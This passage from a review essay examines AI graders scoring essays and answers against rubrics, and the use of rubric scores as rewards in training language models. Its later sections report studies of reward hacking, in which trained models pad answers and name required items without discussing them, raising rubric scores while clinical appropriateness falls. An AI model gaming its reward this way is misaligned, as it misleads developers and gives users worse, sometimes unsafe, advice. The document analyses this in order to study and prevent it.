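*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026), a smaller study that is also not peer reviewed, compared ChatGPT (version not given in the abstract) with two instructors on 930 written responses from university courses. A correction for each course cut the average error from 1.62 points to 1.22 on a 15-point scale, but raised the intraclass correlation only from .774 to .782. The correction may have helped by adjusting for differences between the courses or for how widely ChatGPT spread its scores. It wasn't removing an overall difference in severity, because ChatGPT's average score was already almost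 the same as the instructors'.

On all five criteria, ChatGPT also agreed better with the average of the two instructors' scores than the instructors agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence for ChatGPT than it seems, because an average of two scores contains less error than a single score and is easier to agree with.

### Whether the criterion scores measure the criteria

Sunkavalli looked for a halo effect in the models' residuals, the parts of their scores that a Rasch model doesn't predict. The average correlation between residuals on different criteria was .26 for the models and .15 for human raters, but the models' figure came from the Brazilian essays and the humans' from the English ones.

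When models and people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

| | Models, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Second set of essays | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No AI model showed more halo than the human rater who showed more of it, of the two in the study. But this doesn't establish that AI models have less halo than humans. The same human raters' halo measured between .00 and .26 when the statistical model included only their ratings, so the result depends heavily on the other scores in the analysis. Sunkavalli considers the question open. A reviewer's objection to the first comparison prompted the second.

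Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to reduce the halo effect. In an exploratory test with 125 essays and six cheap models, it cut the median halo from .31 to .16, with reductions in five of the six models. The test doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate. Separate calls are a quicker version of the separate passes that human raters find so slow, and each new call doesn't include the scores from the last one. But the calls all use the same model, so any feature of the essay that it overvalues can still affect every score.

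Even when a model scores each criterion in a separate call, the score may mostly reflect the essay's overall quality. Bannò, Knill and Gales (*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, 2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 people had rated on ten qualities and overall. They kept the 12 most suitable raters and combined their ratings into a reference score for each quality, adjusted for rater severity. Three models then scored each quality with its own prompt and also gave an overall score.

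The table gives rank correlations with the reference scores for three of the qualities. "Own" means the prompt for that quality, and "overall" means the prompt for a holistic score.

| Grader | Complexity: own | Complexity: overall | Logic: own | Logic: overall | Willingness to communicate: own | Willingness to communicate: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | .848 | .927 | .810 | .921 | .340 | .910 |
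| Qwen 2.5 72B (September 2024) | .753 | .738 | .769 | .764 | .457 | .754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | .814 | .758 | .824 | .771 | .554 | .724 |
| One human rater | .737 | .763 | .723 | .762 | .696 | .750 |

GPT-4.1's overall score was a better guide to complexity than its complexity score, and the same was true of a single human rater. For Qwen and Llama, the scores from separate prompts for complexity and logic were better guides to those criteria than the overall score. For willingness to communicate, the overall score was the better guide for every grader.

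This is possible because the reference scores for these qualities correlated with the reference score for overall quality at between .976 and .993, so almost any good measure of overall quality will predict all of them. Similarly, a test's total score can predict a true subscore better than the observed subscore does. A model's high correlation with human scores for "logic" is therefore very little evidence that it has judged the logic. The raters had given their overall score first, which may have made their criterion scores more alike than the qualities were.

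Bannò and colleagues therefore also tested whether graders could tell which qualities were unusually weak or strong for a particular writer. Their measure combines the share of flagged qualities that were correct with the share of unusual qualities that the grader found, and gives more weight to the first. A grader that flagged every quality would score about 12 out of 100.

| Grader | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
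|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

The paper concludes that models tend to be better than one rater at finding weaknesses, while people are better at finding strengths. The averages hardly support this, since GPT-4.1 was the only model to beat the human rater on weaknesses, and Llama 3.1 beat the human rater on strengths. The comparison also favours people, because each rater's own scores helped to form the reference. A better reading is that a single human rater and a single model are both poor at this task. The average of two human raters did better than any of the models.

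### Harsh marks for grammar

A model can also create a false profile by being harsher on some criteria than on others. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI (August 2025). The models gave each of 24,728 American school essays one overall score, and scored two collections of essays by learners of English on separate criteria.

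Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human scores. Its quadratic weighted kappa was .60 for the holistic scores, compared with averages of .41 and .32 for the criterion scores in the other two collections. This difference doesn't show that the model would do better on the same essays with a holistic rubric, because the essays, writers and raters all differed between collections. Human scores also varied less in the collection with the lowest agreement, which makes a high kappa harder to reach.

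The differences between criteria are more informative, because they come from the same essays. On ELLIPSE, a collection of learners' essays scored from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B's scores averaged 0.12 points below the human raters' for cohesion, but 1.04 below for grammar and 1.05 below for conventions. A school that used these scores as feedback would tell many pupils to work on their grammar when human raters thought it was no worse than their cohesion. This error is fairly easy to correct, since five human-scored essays were usually enough to detect it.

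Giving Llama 3.1 70B the full level descriptions instead of just the name of the scale raised its agreement on the holistic scores from .53 to .60 but lowered its agreement on the ELLIPSE criteria from .32 to .24. Kucia and colleagues suggest that too many requirements at once interfere with each other. The model may also have applied the descriptions more literally than the raters did.

Newer models also scored ELLIPSE harshly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026. The human raters put 36 percent of their scores at level 4 or 5, but no model put more than about 4 percent there. The models exactly matched the human reference score only 14 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for one rater against the others. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote their own version of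 the rubric, so the models may have lacked conventions that the raters knew.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Developers also use AI graders to score other models' answers, usually with long checklists. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, tests chatbots on health questions with criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such checklists "atomic" rubrics.

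Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three models' verdicts with the majority verdict of the human raters on a sample of HealthBench replies. Gemini matched the majority on 80 percent of the criteria, DeepSeek on 76 percent and Luna on 70 percent. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often one physician would match the majority of the others, or how often graders would agree by chance. HealthBench's developers also refined the criteria to suit their own grader, so agreement could be lower on an unadjusted checklist.

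The same study tested whether a model should judge one criterion per call or read the whole rubric at once. The model gives a separate verdict on each criterion even when it reads the whole rubric, so this isn't holistic scoring. The sample had 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks that included essays, chemistry answers and dialogues.

We can compare the two modes by measuring each against Jev, a classifier whose verdicts stayed fixed. Jev reads the whole rubric and returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. It differed significantly from the three models in 8 of 27 comparisons when they judged each criterion in a separate call, and in 7 of 27 when they read the whole rubric. This evidence is only indirect, but it doesn't suggest that separate calls made the models much more accurate. Reading the whole rubric was about 45 percent cheaper for Luna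 and Gemini and 18 percent cheaper for DeepSeek.

This is consistent with the result that separate calls reduce halo. Halo matters most when a rater scores an essay on several similar scales, such as content and organization. A general impression is less likely to affect the answer to a question like "does the reply mention calling an ambulance?"

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a rubric into parts often made scores worse. They used 235 American school essays that experts had scored from 1 to 6. In one method, the model read the experts' holistic rubric and gave a score in a single call. In the other, OpenAI's o4-mini first broke the rubric into two criteria with three parts each, and the researchers used artificial essays to choose the parts' weights.

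Models also graded 48 answers to biology questions, either with all the requirements in one call or with a separate call for each one. The table gives the average error, adjusted to make the two tasks comparable.

| Model and release year | Essays: whole rubric | Essays: split into parts | Biology: whole list | Biology: item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | .119 | .155 | .131 | .146 |
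| GPT-4o mini (2024) | .129 | .167 | .175 | .148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | .136 | .180 | .263 | .155 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | .134 | .136 | .120 | .144 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | .128 | .142 | .152 | .136 |

Splitting the essay rubric increased the error for every model, though only barely for GPT-4.1. On HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, splitting roughly doubled or tripled the error for most models.

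This is good evidence against having a model rewrite a holistic rubric as a list of parts, but a poor test of analytic scoring in general. The experts had scored the essays holistically, so the whole-rubric method used the same instructions they had. The split method had to add up scores for the parts to get an overall score, with weights that nobody had tested on real essays. The study doesn't show which method would better match expert scores for organization or evidence.

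On the biology task, scoring item by item helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, which fits the idea that weaker models have trouble with many requirements at once. But with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On a fourth task, in which experts graded records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, scoring item by item increased the error for all five models.

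Dev and colleagues tested five models that were affordable and widely available at the time, and left out reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all five. Dev and colleagues' recommendation to use a single call is a reasonable starting point, but a developer should test it again on the model that will do the grading.

### Where the comparison with human raters fails

An AI grader doesn't get tired, and if every call contains only the rubric and one essay, it treats the hundredth essay the same as the first and can't compare it with the one before. Human raters' standards drift over a long day, which is why the National Writing Project's scorers recalibrate after meals.

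Repeating a study is also very cheap. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, and no study could afford to pay people for that many readings. A school can measure how severely a model grades with the school's own rubric by paying for the calls and having people mark a few dozen essays.

AI grading is cheap, but it doesn't provide independent opinions. If a thousand schools use the same model, any odd preference it has affects all of their essays, while a teacher's odd preference affects only the essays that teacher reads. A second reading by the same model will usually confirm the first.

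Using different models helps less than we might expect, because they often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 cases in which Jev was most confident of a verdict that differed from the human one. The three language models, from three other companies, agreed with Jev 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. For a second classifier, the Decider, the figures were 87 and 48 percent. Combining several graders' verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate grader alone.

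Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because most of Jev's confident errors were on questions where the human raters disagreed. But some were on questions where the raters were unanimous, so shared mistakes probably explain part of the pattern. The gain from using three models in the dependability table above therefore overstates the gain in accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three models with more expensive ones from the same companies, 95 percent of the verdicts still repeated Jev's confident errors.

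An AI grader can also change overnight. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions on the same Brazilian essays:

| Change of version | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, average scores would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Newer versions weren't consistently harsher or more lenient, so the school couldn't have predicted the direction. Agreement with the human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same.

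The school may not be able to keep the old version either. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only 11 models scored the English essays.

A school can catch most of these changes by having both versions score a fixed set of essays before it switches. With 20 essays, this check would detect four of the five changes in the table at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus would take about 100 essays. If the check finds a shift, people have to mark a sample of essays so that the school can correct the new version's severity before comparing the two year groups.

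## Rubric scores as rewards in training language models

Developers also use AI graders' scores to train language models, so the rubric affects how the models write. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write responses like those with high rewards. In mathematics and programming, software can produce the reward by checking the answer. No such check exists for medical advice or a letter, so developers can use a rubric score instead.

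### How a rubric becomes a reward

1. The developer gives each prompt a list of criteria with weights, often written by a strong language model.
2. The model in training writes several responses to the prompt.
3. An AI grader decides whether each response meets each criterion (1) or not (0).
4. A formula combines these verdicts into one reward per response.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model slightly, so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

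The usual formula is a normalized weighted sum:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the weights

Dividing the weighted score by the sum of the weights keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has. If a criterion names an error, such as giving false information, a response earns the points by avoiding it.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same prompt:

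advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four responses have rewards of .8, .5, .5 and .2, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best response more likely and the worst one less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect. Lowering all four rewards equally doesn't change the advantages, so a grader's overall severity matters much less here than at a school with a pass mark.

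### Explicit and implicit aggregation

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the response and all the criteria, then gives one overall rating, such as 7 out of 10. The British university markers did much the same with their grids of criteria.

Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. One answer says only to call an ambulance. A longer one meets every other criterion in the rubric but never mentions an ambulance.

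| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Names possible causes of the pain | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the risk factors for heart disease | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests keeping a record of symptoms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **.5** | **.5** |

Explicit aggregation gives these answers the same reward, although the long one could lead to the user's death. With implicit aggregation, a grader that detects the emergency can rate the short answer much higher. It could also give the long one a high rating for its detail, and the developer wouldn't see why.

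Raising the ambulance criterion's weight from 5 to 7 changes the rewards to .58 for the short answer and .42 for the long one. However, a model that rarely recommends an ambulance can still raise its average reward by adding the other three items. A required minimum prevents this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 0 to any response that clearly fails an essential criterion. Under that rule, with the original weight of 5, the short answer would get .5 and the long one 0.

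Yu and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images, and its average over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with rewards for correct final answers alone. The benchmarks mostly have known answers, so the measured gain doesn't depend on a rubric. But the researchers also changed other parts of the reward, so it is unclear how much the minimum helped. A drawback of the minimum is that if every response to a prompt fails the essential criterion, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO.

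Critical criteria in real rubrics often carry much less than half the total weight. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, analyzed 60 expert-written rubrics from two tests of AI agents. On average, a response that failed only the lightest essential criterion could still keep 95 percent of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could check, the less essential criteria tended to have more weight. However, five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, and the people who wrote the rubrics may have judged this better. Some of the ten results could also be due to chance, since a rubric with few criteria can easily show a negative correlation between importance and weight.

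### What human assessment predicts

If models respond to rubrics as people do, they should make up for failing critical criteria by meeting easy ones, much as a thorough student can outscore an expert physician on a long clinical checklist. Qualities the rubric doesn't name should decline, which critics of school rubrics call construct narrowing. Criteria whose scores rise and fall together should provide less information than the same number of independent criteria, which is why many subscores add nothing to a total score.

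A higher score on the kind of rubric used in training can't test these predictions, because training would raise that score whether or not they were right. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on science rubrics from .232 to .643 by training it on rubrics of the same kind. People checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with about 91 percent of them, but those verdicts were on a separate set of responses, so the check doesn't show that the trained model's answers were good.

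### Evidence that rubric rewards help

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, provide better evidence of real gains. They collected 130,000 instructions from users' conversations with chatbots and had a model write a weighted list of requirements for each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored responses on each requirement from 0 to 100, and a program helped check requirements such as word counts.

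The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer whichever response in a pair had the higher weighted average. They repeated the training with scores from other sources, including the same large model scoring without a checklist. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, while InFoBench breaks more open-ended instructions into requirements.

| Source of the training scores | IFEval | InFoBench |
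|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Checklist for each instruction | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| One overall score from the same model | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Four fixed qualities, scored by the same model | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| ArmoRM, a model trained to predict preferences | 76.0 | 83.5 |

Only the checklist improved results on all five benchmarks in the study, though another preference model did much better on one of them. This seems to favor analytic over holistic scoring, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of scoring criteria one by one from the benefit of having criteria, because the grader without a checklist had to work out what to look for. No people judged the trained model's answers. IFEval, which is scored by a program, is the most independent check here, and the gain on it was smaller.

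Gunjal and colleagues gave graders the same kind of criteria with both scoring methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with 7 to 20 criteria that a stronger model had written from a reference answer. GPT-4o mini graded the responses in three main ways: a weighted sum of verdicts on the individual criteria, a single 1-to-10 rating given after reading the criteria, and a single 1-to-10 rating given without them (a Likert rating).

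The single rating guided by criteria gave the best results overall. It beat the plain Likert rating by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, which consists of health conversations with physicians' criteria, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31 percent. The weighted sum also outperformed the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues call its fixed weights brittle.

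In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using only overall ratings:

| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric and the reference answer each helped by about 8 points alone and by 12 together. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points, which is no real evidence of that. The rubrics may also have helped by passing on knowledge from the stronger models that wrote them.

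In the main experiment, the test criteria differed from the training criteria because HealthBench has its own rubrics. But GPT-4o mini graded with both sets, so a style that inflated scores in training could also inflate them in the test. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because multiple-choice answers get no credit for style.

### Whether easy criteria make up for critical ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests compensation most directly. The researchers kept the criteria and training algorithm fixed and changed only how they turned the grader's judgments into a reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts and scored its HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, the kind of score that training increases. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising clinicians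 wrote and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

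Each result for a trained model is an average over three training runs. With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria.

In the grouped version, a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the chest-pain rubric had one group for the ambulance and the possible causes, worth 7 points, and another for the remaining two criteria, worth 3. The long answer would score .3, and adding the ambulance would raise it to 1.0, a gain of .7 compared with .5 under the weighted sum. The short answer would score 0 because it completes neither group. Grouping increases the reward for meeting the last criterion in a group, but it doesn't guarantee that the safest answer gets the highest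 reward.

An experiment helps explain the result. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

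Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. By that standard, removing the key advice barely lowered the reward under either rule. Grouping seems to have helped because it stopped rewarding easy additions, but it did not raise the reward for including the key advice.

This is good evidence that summing separate verdicts can do harm, but summing explains less of the harm than the researchers suggest. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points. In the grouped version, it recovered 8.9 points and the overall score recovered 10.7, but more than 60 percent of the loss remained. The researchers attribute the rest to adding points across groups, which still rewards the model for writing more. Yet when they put all the criteria into a single group, so that there was nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9.

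Length may account for some of the rest. After training on the weighted sum, the model's answers were four times as long as before. A lower response limit cut their length by 42 percent and left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1. The researchers take this as evidence that length was not the cause, but the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at the original length.

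Training the same model to imitate example responses from the dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, matching or exceeding every rubric reward on both measures, so the training data were not the problem. Imitation did lower the model's scores on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

The damage also depended on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing (these figures come from a different sample of prompts). Changing only the aggregation helped in dialogue as well as medicine, but recovered little of the loss in science. Weighted sums therefore risk compensation but don't always lead to it.

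An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the clinicians' criteria, and no people compared the answers. The researchers also had DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Luna compare pairs of answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66 percent of pairs and Luna in 94 percent. In science, DeepSeek preferred it in 1 percent and Luna in 90 percent, so we can't tell from these judgments whether training improved the science answers.

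### Qualities the rubric does not name

In their early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can mention every requirement on a checklist without helping the person who asked. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone, and they gave it the maximum weight. Human rubric writers can also add a criterion when they notice that raters or pupils are neglecting something.

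Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of decline in a model trained on medical and science questions. They first had to rule out grading mistakes, because a reward can rise when a weak grader gives credit for criteria the response doesn't meet. They trained one version with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then used three leading models to check the graders' verdicts.

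During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak grader but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one.

Training with the stronger grader did not solve the problem of qualities the rubric doesn't name. AI judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This fits the prediction, since the criteria mostly rewarded including particular content, and a longer answer has more room for both required facts and false ones. But the evidence that these criteria caused the decline is only correlational. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, and the disagreement over science answers described above shows how much a result can depend on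 which model does the judging.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum didn't penalize an unnecessary high-risk test because no criterion forbade it. The paper's rewritten rubrics include failure conditions for such cases, and with them, adding the test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Removing the failure conditions lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, but with three training runs, that difference could be chance. Adding the missing quality to the rubric is still sensible, but a developer has to know what is missing, and a model may learn a new way to raise its score after the rubric is finished.

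*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't fit its answers to a fixed list. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same shortened list. Removing criteria might discourage answers that follow a template, but it can't reward a quality that was never on the list. If every criterion is equally likely to be removed, a response can still, on average, make up for failing critical criteria by meeting easy ones.

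### Correlated criteria and a measurement model

A weighted sum counts each verdict as separate evidence. If the chest-pain list includes both "names possible causes" and "explains what may be causing the pain," one sentence can earn both sets of points. This overlap mainly wastes a human rater's time, but in training it rewards that sentence twice, whatever weight the developer meant it to have.

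Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a model from educational testing. It assumes that each response has one underlying quality and that every criterion becomes more likely to be met as quality rises:

chance of meeting a criterion = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

Φ converts its input into a probability, which is .5 when quality equals difficulty. Discrimination measures how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the researchers update it during training. The reward is the estimate of quality that best fits all of a response's verdicts, together with a starting assumption that most responses are near the average.

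For example, suppose two criteria each have a discrimination of 1, their difficulties are 0 and 2, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, a response that meets only one of them scores .5 under the usual formula. Under the measurement model, it scores about .43 if it meets the easier criterion and about .62 if it meets the harder one.

This reward doesn't use the developer's weights, so it can't prevent less important criteria from outweighing a critical one. If all four chest-pain criteria were equally difficult and discriminating, the long answer would beat the short one because it meets three of them. The method measures how informative a verdict is about an answer's general quality, but advice to call an ambulance can be vital even if its presence is a weak indicator of that quality.

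With Qwen3.5-4B, the measurement model's average score over four sets of rubrics was 1.7 points higher than the weighted sum's. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 1.7-point difference could easily be luck. They also measured success mainly by the share of criteria met on the same kind of rubric used in training. On two other benchmarks, which also use rubrics, the gains were 0.1 to 0.7 points. With the measurement model, typical responses were 11 to 48 percent shorter than with the weighted sum, depending on the model trained, and scored about the same. The shorter answers may contain less padding, but nobody tested whether they were more useful.

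The same study gives mixed evidence on how informative the criteria are. In each group of responses, between 52 and 81 percent of criteria received the same verdict for every response. Under a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it can't affect how the responses compare. General quality also explained 73 to 85 percent of the dependence between verdicts, and criteria with similar wording were often related beyond what general quality explained. This resembles the essay studies in which most criteria reflected one overall impression.

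However, the extra criteria had some use. When the grader judged only a random half of them, the weighted sum's score fell by 2.3 points, nearly all of the 2.4-point gain from training. When the researchers used the measurement model to choose the most informative half, the score stayed within 0.1 points of a weighted sum of all the criteria. A long list may therefore contain much repetition, but the developer needs to know which criteria to drop.

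### Where the analogy with teaching fails

Pupils can adapt to a rubric only if they know something about it, so a school can limit coaching by keeping the details secret. Secrecy wouldn't stop a model from adapting. It usually sees only the prompt during training, but it writes many responses, and training makes those that happen to fit the rubric more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely a model's ordinary answers resembled those it wrote when given the rubric. With the stronger graders, this resemblance correlated with the reward at between .91 and .97, so the model had in effect learned some of the rubric's criteria without seeing them.

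GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. If none of the model's responses recommends an ambulance, GRPO has no such response to reinforce. A teacher, by contrast, can explain the idea to a pupil who has never thought of it.

Criteria written for a single task are more useful for training models than for teaching, where Popham thought them useless. A model trains on thousands of prompts, each with its own list of criteria, so it can't succeed by memorizing one list. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general qualities, and Viswanathan and colleagues found that their checklists worked better than four fixed qualities.

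Separate lists of criteria can share a bias. If most of them reward mentioning things, the model can learn to mention more things in all its responses. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe exploitation of a rubric as overfitting, the error of fitting one imperfect sample too closely, but writing more lists in the same style would not correct a bias they share.

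The biggest difference between pupils and models is the intensity of the training. Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt, for a total of 153,600 graded responses. No pupil gets nearly that much practice with a rubric. Training also directly changes how likely a model is to say that chest pain can be an emergency, whereas a pupil who knows this will probably say it whether or not it earns marks.

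Harm can appear early in training. When the researchers retrained the medical models and tested them along the way, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have missed this drop. To catch it, the developer would need to keep some criteria out of training, preferably ones written by different people, and check the model's answers against them every few dozen steps.
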